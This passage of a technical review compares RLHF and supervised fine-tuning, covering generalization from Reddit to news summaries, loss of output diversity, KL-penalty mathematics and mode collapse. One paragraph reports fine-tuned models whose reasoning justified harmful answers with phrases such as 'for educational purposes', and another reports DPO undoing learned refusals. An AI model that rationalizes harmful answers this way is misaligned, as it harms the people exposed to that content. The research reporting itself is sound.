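|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's win rate, GPT-4 judging | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| Model's win rate, people judging | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Agreement between GPT-4 and people | 69% | 72% | 74% | 72% |
| Agreement if a judge always chose the reference | 52% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

On news, GPT-4 favored the RLHF model over the SFT model by 16 points, but people gave the two models the same win rate. GPT-4 and people also disagreed about which model's win rate dropped more between Reddit and news. With GPT-4 judging, the RLHF model dropped 16 points and the SFT model 32, while with people judging, the RLHF model dropped 18 and the SFT model 10.

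The last row of the table, which follows from the human win rates, gives reason to doubt Kirk and colleagues' description of the agreement between GPT-4 and people as good. People preferred the reference to the news summary 70% of the time, so a judge that always chose the reference would have agreed with them 70% of the time. GPT-4's agreement was hardly better, at 72% and 74%. On the Reddit posts, GPT-4 beat that baseline by 12 and 17 points, so these data support its use there much more strongly.

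The check is too small to overturn the main result. GPT-4's 24% and 8% are six and two wins out of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The human figures come from 50 judgments per model. If those judgments are treated as independent, the figures are compatible with a true difference of up to about 18 points in either direction, so they can't show whether RLHF writes better news summaries. The human evidence is much stronger for instructions, because the 11-point advantage of PPO over SFT in *AlpacaFarm* comes from 805 instructions.

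### A baseline that learned from an RLHF model

The source of the demonstrations also complicates the instruction-following results. The SFT model in this half of the study learned to imitate text-davinci-003, which was itself an RLHF model. Dubois and colleagues note that text-davinci-003 was the only model in OpenAI's "instruct" series to use reinforcement learning with PPO. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by Scale, a data-labeling company that supplied human feedback to OpenAI, confirms this and describes text-davinci-003 as a true RLHF model, trained with PPO against a reward model.

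The study therefore compares imitating an RLHF model with imitating that model and then doing further RLHF, not learning from people's demonstrations with learning from their preferences. The SFT model may already have gained some benefits of preference training through the demonstrations. If so, the study would understate the difference between RLHF and SFT on human-written answers. Undesirable habits, such as wordiness, can spread in the same way. Scale found that text-davinci-003 wrote about 65% more text than its predecessor, text-davinci-002, when summarizing the same Wikipedia passages. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and highly rated model answers, without PPO, but the two models may also have differed in other ways.

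Because text-davinci-003 wrote both the demonstrations and the reference answers, the win rates compare each model with the one it was trained to imitate. A perfect imitation would win about half the time. With human judges, the SFT model won 44.3% of the time and the PPO model won 55.1%, which illustrates how training on preferences can take a model past the quality of its demonstrations.

The summarization experiments don't have this problem, since people wrote the summaries in the SFT data.

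### How much diversity did RLHF remove?

In the LLaMA experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that the RLHF model's 16 summaries of each post varied much less than the SFT model's. EAD, which measures variety in wording, fell by roughly half, and Sentence-BERT diversity, which measures variety in meaning, also fell substantially. Diversity across inputs fell much less, and all three methods scored within a few hundredths of one another on both measures. The inference-based measure of logical diversity showed no meaningful difference between the models, either per input or across inputs.

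The narrowing was far more extreme in the OPT models. For the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, the scores were:

| Measure | Per input, SFT | Per input, RLHF | Across inputs, SFT | Across inputs, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (EAD) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning (Sentence-BERT) | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logic (inference-based) | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

An EAD of 0.07 is close to the lowest possible value. If all 16 summaries were identical and no n-gram repeated within a summary, only one in 16 of their n-grams would be new, for a score of about 0.06. So this RLHF model wrote almost the same summary of a post every time. The strongly negative logic score is consistent with that, because identical summaries imply one another. The finding of unchanged logical diversity therefore holds for LLaMA but not for OPT.

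Yet the same model's across-input diversity was equal to SFT's. It wrote nearly the same summary every time it was given a particular post, but its summaries of different posts differed as much as before. Someone who asks for 16 summaries of one post to choose from would therefore find them nearly identical, while a reader who asks for only one summary of each post would notice no loss of variety.

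Kirk and colleagues describe the small drop in LLaMA's across-input diversity as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF can push a model toward one style of text whatever the prompt. Best-of-16 showed no such drop on the measures of wording and meaning, so using a reward model does not by itself cause it. Results for the OPT models were less consistent: the smallest, with 125 million parameters, lost across-input diversity on every measure, with EAD falling from 0.86 to 0.69, but the difference disappeared at the largest size. The evidence that RLHF narrows the range of responses to a single prompt is much stronger than the evidence that it produces a uniform style across prompts.

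RLHF can narrow a model's outputs even when the reward model doesn't reflect human preferences. For the three smallest OPT models, the reward models agreed with people about which summary was better 48%, 50% and 54% of the time, which is about chance. RLHF still reduced per-input EAD from about 0.8 to 0.15 or less. People's preference for a particular kind of summary is therefore unlikely to explain the loss of diversity in these models.

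These results all concern summaries. Kirk and colleagues also ran initial diversity tests on the instruction-following models but saw no meaningful differences. They suspect the measures are at fault, since these suit outputs of about a sentence, and note that RLHF's longer answers distort the scores. Another possibility is that text-davinci-003, which wrote the demonstrations, already gave narrow answers. The SFT model would then have learned to do the same, leaving little diversity for RLHF to remove. The results don't show which explanation is right. The diversity finding therefore rests on summarization, where the researchers say variety matters less than it does for a chatbot.

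### Could a stronger KL penalty restore diversity?

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its SFT starting point, would reduce the loss of diversity under RLHF. They trained the LLaMA summarization model with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Higher values generally lowered the win rate and also lowered per-input diversity, although the researchers had expected to lose some performance and gain some diversity.

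According to the formula for the ideal RLHF model, a larger β should bring the model closer to the more varied SFT model. Instead, the model became less varied as β rose toward 1.0, so it is unlikely to be close to that ideal. This suggests that the loss of diversity comes at least partly from how PPO carries out the optimization, not from the objective alone. The experiment doesn't identify what went wrong or show whether a different algorithm with the same penalty would keep more diversity.

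Kirk and colleagues describe their findings as an inherent trade-off between generalization and diversity, but add that they don't know whether it is fundamental to RLHF or a flaw in current methods. They suspect some of both. They suggest considering SFT for uses that need many different outputs, such as writing stories or generating attacks to test another model, and RLHF where prompts will differ greatly from the training data.

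The study's summarization results include a partial exception to the trade-off between generalization and diversity. Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both Reddit posts and news, and its across-input diversity in wording and meaning was similar to SFT's or higher. The researchers compared per-input diversity only between SFT and RLHF, so they did not establish whether best-of-16 also avoids the larger per-input loss seen with RLHF.

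## Has the generalization advantage held up, and what would explain it?

RLHF's advantage on unfamiliar prompts has held up only in part. In 2026, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the test of training on Reddit posts and evaluating on news articles, using newer base models and five kinds of preference training. RLHF raised the win rate on news about 23 points above SFT with Llama 3.1 8B, but under 4 points with OLMo 3 7B. When models trained on engineering questions were tested on cooking questions, RLHF did no better than SFT on average. Changing the training data made more difference than changing the method.

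### From Reddit posts to news articles

Besides DPO, the study covers two online methods, PPO and GRPO, and two other offline methods, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) and odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO). KTO needs only single answers, each labeled desirable or undesirable. ORPO uses the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer and adds a penalty on the rejected one.

For summarization, the researchers used about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They first trained a model with SFT on Reddit, then applied each preference method to it. The judge compared every summary with a human-written reference. The results for Llama were:

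| Training, on Reddit data only | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 points |
| SFT | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 points |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 points |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.06% | 51.10% | 29.96 points |
| SFT, then ORPO | 60.96% | 35.30% | 25.66 points |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% | −15.39 points |
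| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 points |

SFT generalized to news better than its reputation suggests. It raised the win rate by 20 points on news and 15 on Reddit, although it used no news articles. The base model had not been trained to write summaries on request, and learning to do that probably helped with both kinds of text.

DPO, PPO and GRPO then added more than 20 points on news and finished within two points of one another. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that offline methods are brittle and fail to transfer unless training includes the new domain. This fits ORPO, which did no better than SFT on news, but not DPO. DPO's gap is large because its Reddit win rate is so high. Any of the three models would have worked for news summaries alone, but DPO was the best choice for summarizing both news and Reddit posts.

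However, DPO depended on the SFT stage. When the researchers applied it directly to the base model, the win rate was 85% on Reddit but only 38% on news.

PPO has a negative gap, meaning it did better on news than on the Reddit posts it trained on, but its Reddit performance also fell during training. It started from an SFT model that won 59.57% of the time on Reddit and ended at 44.30%, slightly below the base model, so it lost everything SFT had added there. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the negative gap partly to this forgetting, which they put down to PPO's known instability in training, and not to a general skill at summarizing. Forgetting can't fully explain the gap, because the news win rate also rose by almost 24 points. Perhaps PPO weakened habits that suit Reddit but hurt on news, such as an informal tone. GRPO reached almost the same win rate on news without getting worse on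 Reddit, so the improvement didn't require forgetting.

The results for OLMo are much less favorable to RLHF. On news, the SFT model won 39% of the time, PPO 42% and GRPO 43%. DPO also reached 42%. ORPO, the weakest method for Llama, was the strongest for OLMo at 54%. SFT had barely changed the base OLMo model's win rates, so the preference methods may have started from a model that had learned little from the demonstrations.

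The paper gives a single figure for each setting, so it is hard to tell how much of this is noise. One result suggests that outcomes are sensitive to training details. Llama won 55% of the time on news after SFT on news alone, but only 35% after SFT on Reddit followed by SFT on news. The researchers suggest that the late training on news damaged the summarizing skill the model had learned from Reddit. That may be right, but it is odd that a model trained last on news did worse on news than one never trained on Reddit.

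### Adding news to the training data

When Karouzos and colleagues mixed human-written news summaries into Llama's SFT data, the win rate on news rose from 36% to 57%. RLHF had produced about the same gain without training on any news. After the mixed SFT, PPO added less than 1 point and GRPO about 3, so most of online RLHF's advantage disappeared once the demonstrations covered the new domain. DPO still added 11 points, reaching 68.50%, even though all its preference comparisons were between Reddit summaries.

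A stronger teacher raised the win rate much further. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model that had already been through post-training, write new summaries, and trained the 8B model on them with ordinary SFT. Changing the subject and the writer separately gave these win rates on news:

| SFT data | Written by people | Written by Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 36.07% | 44.15% |
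| News summaries | 54.90% | 83.37% |

Without teacher-written news summaries, the best preference method, mixed SFT followed by DPO, reached a win rate of 68.50%, well below 83.37%. Preference training on top of the teacher's full set of news summaries didn't help. DPO lowered the win rate to 78.50%, and GRPO, KTO and ORPO all finished between 80% and 83.1%.

The full gain depended on having both relevant data and a better writer. Human-written news summaries added 19 points and teacher-written Reddit summaries added 8, while the two changes together added 47, far more than the sum of the separate gains. Karouzos and colleagues are right that a better writer alone wasn't enough, but they attribute most of the benefit to the relevance of the data, which produced less than half of it alone.

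Part of that 47-point gain probably reflects the judge's preference for the teacher's summaries. In a check of 200 pairs per task, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's news summary to the human one 96.5% of the time. With this judge, a small model that imitates the teacher well will therefore beat the human references nearly always. The researchers compared the judge with people only on question answering, so they don't know whether people would agree with it about the news summaries.

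With only a tenth of the teacher's summaries, SFT still reached about the same win rate, 83.68%, and KTO reached 84.38%. This suggests that the small model was learning a writing style more than it was learning knowledge.

### Cooking questions and harmful requests

For question answering, the training data came from r/AskEngineers and the new prompts from r/AskCulinary, two Reddit forums. The Llama base model already did better on cooking (61%) than on engineering (55%), and most methods had gaps within a few points of zero. After training on engineering, the win rates on cooking were:

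| Model | SFT | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

RLHF thus had no reliable advantage over SFT for Llama and was about 6 points worse for OLMo. Both forums pair practical questions with direct answers, so there may have been little for a better method to fix. Kirk and colleagues suggested that RLHF's advantage grows as prompts become less familiar. If so, it should be weakest for a small shift like this one.

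The judge also missed some of the difference between the forums. When asked why cooks put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, a DPO model trained on engineering explained how the vegetables manage fat, smoke and the risk of fire, while the base model said they flavor the gravy. Karouzos and colleagues built a second judge with instructions to penalize engineering-style answers about food. With that judge, Llama's SFT model dropped 3 points and its DPO model dropped 4. Both methods therefore had a modest and about equal failure to adapt, which the near-zero gaps did not show.

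The safety test measured whether training on cybercrime data carried over to requests about violence and physical harm. The score is the percentage of answers that OpenAI's moderation service doesn't flag. On violence, the base Llama model scored 33% and the base OLMo model scored 48%. After SFT on the cybercrime data, the models scored 39% to 42%, so SFT may have helped Llama but not OLMo. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime comparisons scored 39.5%, no better than SFT.

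Karouzos and colleagues interpret the SFT result as showing that refusal of cybercrime requests doesn't transfer to violent ones. The GRPO model, at least, had little refusal to transfer, because it scored only 43.9% on cybercrime itself. This may be because the labels recorded which of two answers was safer, and the safer one could still be harmful. But KTO scored 76% on violence when applied directly to OLMo, compared with 58% for DPO, even though KTO's "desirable" and "undesirable" labels came from the same comparisons.

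As with summarization, teacher-written data had the largest effect. The teacher was instructed to decline harmful requests and offer a safe alternative. SFT on its answers to the violent requests brought OLMo to 95.6% on violence and 99.8% on cybercrime, so safe behavior carried over from one kind of harm to another. GRPO with a reward model trained on the teacher's data did equally well. DPO, however, cut the OLMo model's scores to 63% and 75%, even though it used the same teacher's answers as the preferred responses. An offline preference method can therefore undo safe behavior learned through SFT, though KTO and ORPO did not.

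### The cost in diversity

Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much 16 summaries of the same news article differed, for the Llama models trained only on Reddit:

| Per-input diversity | SFT | KTO | GRPO | ORPO | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning (Sentence-BERT) | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Wording (EAD) | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Every preference method reduced both kinds of diversity, which agrees with the earlier finding for PPO. The size of the loss didn't depend on whether training was online. PPO lost the most diversity in meaning, while the other online method lost less than DPO or ORPO. Lower diversity didn't always come with better summaries, since ORPO reduced diversity without improving on SFT's win rate on news.

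Some of SFT's variety may come from poor summaries, because random errors also make outputs differ. Llama won far more often after SFT on human-written news summaries, and its diversity of meaning was 0.30, lower than the GRPO model's score after training on Reddit. A reader comparing only those two models would conclude that RLHF preserved more diversity than SFT.

SFT on the teacher's news summaries reduced diversity of meaning to 0.07, lower than any preference method trained on Reddit. The DPO model trained on the same summaries also scored 0.07. It described articles about food fads, a Greek island and football technology in the same way, beginning with "The article discusses" and then saying what the author advises or describes. About 10% of summaries from models trained on the teacher's data followed this pattern, compared with 10.5% of the teacher's own summaries and about 0.2% of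 the human references. The SFT model that won 83% of the time on news was therefore among the least varied in the study, although it had no preference training.

### Does training on the model's own answers help?

SFT trains a model only on someone else's answers, but in use the model continues from its own words, which may contain a mistake that appears in no demonstration. Online RLHF trains on the model's own answers, so it can discourage the mistakes that model makes. Karouzos and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the online methods have smaller gaps. Each step of offline training strengthens whatever separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones in the same fixed set of Reddit comparisons.

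Swamy and colleagues used Reddit summaries to test whether training on the model's own answers helps. They compared offline and online versions of DPO with the same starting model, preference data, settings and number of training steps. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model chose the best and worst as a new training pair. The online version won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries. Since both versions used DPO, PPO's way of updating the model can't explain the difference.

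However, the win rate hardly improved when the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, which gave the model more of its own answers to learn from. They also question the argument about recovering from mistakes, because a language model can't normally delete what it has written.

A short proof in the same paper shows that sampling has no value by itself. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) treats the demonstration as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser, without asking anyone which is better. In a simple version of SPIN, the average contribution of the model's own answers to the update is proportional to:

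Σ_y π_θ(y|x)·∇log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that increases a quantity fastest. The first step uses ∇log π = ∇π/π, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Lowering the log-probability of every answer in proportion to how often the model writes it therefore has no net effect, leaving exactly the SFT update. The model's own answers become useful only when something distinguishes the good ones from the bad.

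### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging is easier to learn than writing, and they illustrate it with a maze. A model can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but to produce routes from any starting point, it must learn the right direction at every cell. If the rule for judging is simple, a reward model can learn it from fewer comparisons.

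In summarization, they found that a reward model much smaller than the writing model chose summaries in best-of-N sampling about as well as one of the same size, and that a much larger one did no better. Judging summaries therefore seemed to need less capacity than writing them.

The other sign came from testing three reward models trained from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons. The first scored the whole answer at once. The second had to express its score as a sum of log-probabilities for each token, as a language model does. The third used DPO's formula, which also measures those probabilities against a reference model. The first was the most accurate on new comparisons and the third was the least. They ranked in the same order when used to choose among many sampled summaries.

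This is a good reason to expect online preference training to outperform offline training on familiar prompts. It is a weaker explanation of generalization to new domains, because all of these tests used Reddit posts. The evidence from news is mixed. Kirk and colleagues' reward model was nearly as accurate on news as on Reddit, which fits the idea that the rule for judging summaries is simple enough to carry over. But although best-of-16 sampling with that reward model improved summaries in both domains, it had the same generalization gap as SFT.

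If this explanation is right, RLHF should also have less of an advantage on tasks where checking an answer takes as long as writing one. For example, an expert may take as long to find the flaw in a legal argument as to write a sound one.

### Does RLHF stay closer to the starting model?

A base model already handles many kinds of text, and training on a narrow set of answers can damage those abilities. A method that changes the model less should therefore preserve more of them. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) makes this argument for online reinforcement learning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the paper as finding that, when both methods teach a new task, SFT shifts the model's output probabilities further than reinforcement learning does and causes more forgetting. Online training can reinforce only answers the model already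 produces, so it tends to settle on a solution close to the original model, whereas SFT pulls the model toward the demonstrations no matter how much they differ from its own answers.

PPO's results on Reddit fit this account poorly, since PPO is an online method with a KL penalty, yet the model lost what it had learned in SFT. They don't refute the account, because Karouzos and colleagues didn't report how far each model moved. The strength of the penalty is also unclear, because their main text gives the coefficient as 0.01 and their list of settings gives 0.10. The DPO learning rate differs tenfold between the same two places, and a large learning rate could move a model further regardless of the method's objective.

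Other experiments have directly tried to keep a model close to its starting point. Lin and colleagues added a mild constraint to SFT on two puzzle tasks. It improved performance when the instructions changed, but less than varying the training prompts did, and it sometimes made performance slightly worse on familiar puzzles. Swamy and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap with online training but didn't close it. They also note that some successful preference methods have no such penalty. Staying close seems to help, but not enough to explain the whole advantage.

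A model could keep all of the base model's ability on news and still fail to apply what it learned from Reddit summaries there. Forgetting less helps only where the base model was already good, and Llama's base model won just 16% of the time on news.

### Do demonstrations teach a model to bluff?

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg described a different problem with SFT in a 2023 essay, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Suppose a labeler answers a question about an obscure village with "It was founded in 1642." If the base model has learned that fact, SFT trains it to answer from what it has learned. If it hasn't, SFT trains it to state the date even though nothing it learned made 1642 more likely than other years. After many such examples, the model may give a confident date whether or not it has learned one.

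In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers. If it doesn't know a date, its guesses will vary and most will be wrong. A reward that penalizes wrong dates more than an admission of ignorance will teach it to say that it doesn't know. It can still give dates when its answers are usually right. The labeler doesn't have to work out what the model knows, which is hard to do when writing a demonstration.

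The argument is plausible for factual questions, but it requires a reward that penalizes false statements. If the people comparing answers don't know when the village was founded, they may prefer the confident guess, and RLHF will then also teach the model to guess. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Karouzos and colleagues tested the idea. It also has little bearing on their summarization results, since the facts a summary needs are in the source text.

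### What do the mathematical guarantees cover?

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, ask how well a model trained on n prompts will do on prompts it hasn't seen. They use a property called uniform stability. Let f_S(x) be the model's expected reward on prompt x, minus the KL penalty, after training on the prompt set S. Now replace one prompt in S and train again. The stability is the largest change this can cause in f on any prompt:

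stability = max over x, S and S′ of |f_S(x) − f_S′(x)|, where S and S′ differ in one prompt

If no single training prompt affects the model much, the model can't have memorized its training set at the expense of other prompts. Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far a perfectly optimized model falls short of the best possible model. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts roughly halve it. Real training stops after T steps, which adds a term proportional to 1/T^(1/4) if each step uses all the prompts, or 1/T^(1/8) if each step uses a random sample. Halving that term takes 16 times as many steps in the first case and 256 times as many in the second.

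The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer, that training uses the true reward instead of a model's estimate of it, and that the training prompts come to cover nearly all the relevant features as their number grows. Most importantly for this comparison, it assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. The guarantee would apply to new Reddit posts but not to news articles, whose relevant features may be missing from the training set. Li and colleagues prove nothing about SFT, so their bounds are a reason to expect RLHF to generalize, but not to expect it to generalize better than SFT.

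### Reasoning tasks and checkable answers

Much of the recent argument about SFT and reinforcement learning concerns puzzles, mathematics and code. Chu and colleagues (2025) popularized the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" after SFT models failed when the rules of a task changed. Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and with a card game about combining numbers to make 24. In Sokoban, every training prompt called the moves up, down, left and right. When new prompts called them 1, 2, 3 and 4, success fell to near zero, because the models still solved the puzzles but gave the moves their old names. Using random words for the moves during training largely fixed this. Adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations helped with larger puzzles, and together the two changes let SFT match or beat reinforcement learning.

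Longer training can also improve how well SFT generalizes. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, verified solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but had improved little elsewhere and was worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its scores had also risen from 44% to 63% on graduate-level science questions and from 38% to 55% on programming. Weaker base models gained much less and tended to copy the length of the solutions. Safety declined even in the stronger models, whose reasoning justified harmful answers with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Karouzos and colleagues trained their summarization models for only one pass, so their SFT baseline may also have been undertrained, although short summaries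 are easier to learn than long solutions.

These results weaken the claim that imitation can only memorize, but they don't settle how SFT compares with RLHF. Lin and colleagues took their worked solutions from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, so their SFT models may have inherited some of its benefits. That training also differs from RLHF because a program can check whether the boxes are in place or the cards make 24, and the standard stays the same on a larger board. No program can check whether a summary is good, so RLHF relies on a reward model that uses noisy human comparisons to estimate quality. Readers may want different things from a summary of a news article than from a summary of a Reddit post, so that estimate can become wrong in a new domain even if the language model maximizes it perfectly.

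## Why do outputs narrow, and is preference training to blame?

Preference training is only partly to blame. Its objective concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers, and labelers' preference for familiar text can narrow the outputs further. But SFT also narrows them when the demonstrations come from a few similar sources. When Karouzos and colleagues followed the open model Olmo 3 through each training stage, SFT removed more variety than DPO did.

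### What does the reward do to the odds?

Suppose an SFT model has four possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a reward model scores them 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The formula for the ideal RLHF model multiplies each probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score. At β = 0.5, the multipliers are 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1. The products are 2.96, 0.82, 0.54 and 0.10, and dividing each by their sum, about 4.4, gives the new probabilities.

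The exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p log p), turns each set of probabilities into an effective number of answers. It is 4 when four answers are equally likely and 1 when one answer is certain.

| Answer | Reward | SFT model | Ideal model, β = 0.5 | Ideal model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40% | 67% | 99.2% |
| B | 0.5 | 30% | 18% | 0.5% |
| C | 0.5 | 20% | 12% | 0.3% |
| D | 0 | 10% | 2% | 0.001% |
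| Effective number of answers | | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.06 |

The training is meant to get rid of D. But B and C may be good answers that scored half a point less than A, and at β = 0.1 the model would write each of them less than once in a hundred tries.

In the ideal solution, answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so the range of good answers narrows only if their rewards differ. Small differences are enough. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used for their main summarization model, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by about seven.

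### Do labelers prefer familiar text?

A reward gap can appear between two equally good answers if people like one of them for the wrong reason. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that labelers favor typical text. They point to psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. A base model's log-probability is a convenient measure of how typical a text is, so they write the reward as:

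r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α·log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the taste for typical text. (They also include a noise term that doesn't affect the result.) Putting this reward into the ideal RLHF solution gives π_ref·exp((r_true + α·log π_ref)/β). Since exp((α/β)·log π_ref) is π_ref raised to the power α/β, the solution becomes:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β)·exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

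When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes the likely answers likelier, much as a low sampling temperature does. If the four answers in the example were equally good and α were 0.5, the effective number would fall with no gain in quality, from 3.6 to 2.9 at β = 0.5, where the exponent is 2, and to 1.6 at β = 0.1, where the exponent is 6.

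To check whether α is positive in real data, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same prompt and correctness rating. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, giving an α of 0.57 ± 0.07 when typicality was measured with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

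This is good evidence that ratings rise with typicality, but it probably overstates the bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clearer answer may be more helpful as well as more probable under a base model. Part of the measured α may therefore reflect real differences in quality.

The estimate also can't go straight into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer on the same reward scale, an α of 0.57 gives an exponent of 1 + 0.57/(100β). That is about 1.1 at β = 0.05, which is a mild effect, and 6.7 at β = 0.001, which is severe. The importance of typicality bias therefore depends heavily on the strength of the KL penalty, β.

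### Why doesn't the KL penalty preserve variety?

The penalty is supposed to keep the model close to the more varied model it started from. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show why this often fails. "Mode collapse" is the usual name for a model settling on one or a few answers. Dividing the ideal solution for one answer by the ideal solution for another removes Z(x) and leaves:

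log(π*(y_1)/π*(y_2)) = log(π_ref(y_1)/π_ref(y_2)) + (r(y_1) − r(y_2))/β

At the optimum, the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities equals their log ratio under the reference model plus the difference in reward divided by β. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. Even perfect optimization with unlimited computing power would then produce a model that gives practically the same answer every time, because the training objective has that solution.

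Equal rewards cause a different problem, because a good answer that the reference model rarely writes stays just as rare relative to other good answers. Training can then preserve the reference model's variety but can't add to it.

The researchers tested the equal-reward case by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, across a range of β values, the model ended up writing only one number, usually 1, which it had favored before training. Under the formula, the two numbers should keep their original odds, so the objective doesn't require 2 to disappear completely, unless the model almost never wrote it to begin with. The way reinforcement learning optimizes probably contributed. If 1 appears more often in the samples, it gets more reinforcement, which makes it appear even more often. Kirk and colleagues'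 finding that a stronger penalty made summaries less varied also suggests that the objective is only part of the cause.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to maximizing average reward, and describes the KL term as only opposing it. A strong enough KL penalty can preserve diversity, but it can also keep the model from learning the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model with the penalty's weight, β, as high as 0.3, far above the usual values. On the PantryPlan task, the model's diversity score was 0.93, compared with 0.91 before training, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 83% of the time. The paper's own method, which keeps retraining the model on correct solutions it has already found, had 80% success and a diversity score of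 only 0.56. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty cut success within eight attempts to 21%, against 82% for the paper's method.

Some researchers have proposed swapping the two models in the KL penalty. The usual version, KL(π‖π_ref), called reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, so the penalty is small when the model stops giving an answer that the reference model would give. The swapped version, KL(π_ref‖π), called forward KL, averages over the reference model's answers and heavily penalizes the loss of any of them. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that training with reverse KL led to a single style of solution, while forward KL produced several.

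GX-Chen and colleagues object that forward KL doesn't solve the problem in general. Its ideal solution is β·π_ref/(Λ − r), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the four-answer example at β = 0.1, this still gives answer A about 90% of the probability, though the effective number rises to 1.5, from 1.06 under reverse KL. Equally good answers again keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because forward KL can reduce the collapse without preventing it.

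### How do demonstrations narrow outputs?

SFT also concentrates probability, because each training step raises the score of the demonstrated token and lowers the scores of the alternatives. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this at a single position in a demonstration. If the model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the demonstration contains the third, one training step changes their raw scores in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The most probable alternative's score falls most, whether or not that token would also have been a good continuation. For example, training on "I like coffee" lowers the probability of "I like tea".

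The loss also keeps falling until the demonstrated token has all the probability. If other demonstrations use "tea" in the same place, they raise its probability too, and the model's probabilities move toward the frequencies in the data. But an SFT set often has just one answer per prompt, so only generalization from other prompts preserves the alternatives.

With enough varied data, SFT can make a model *more* diverse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, or how similar they are on average. They prove that this collision rate C can't be far from that of the target distribution p if the model q has learned p well:

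|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the two rates differ by at most 0.1. The researchers then fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers and others less, and SFT moved both toward the human level.

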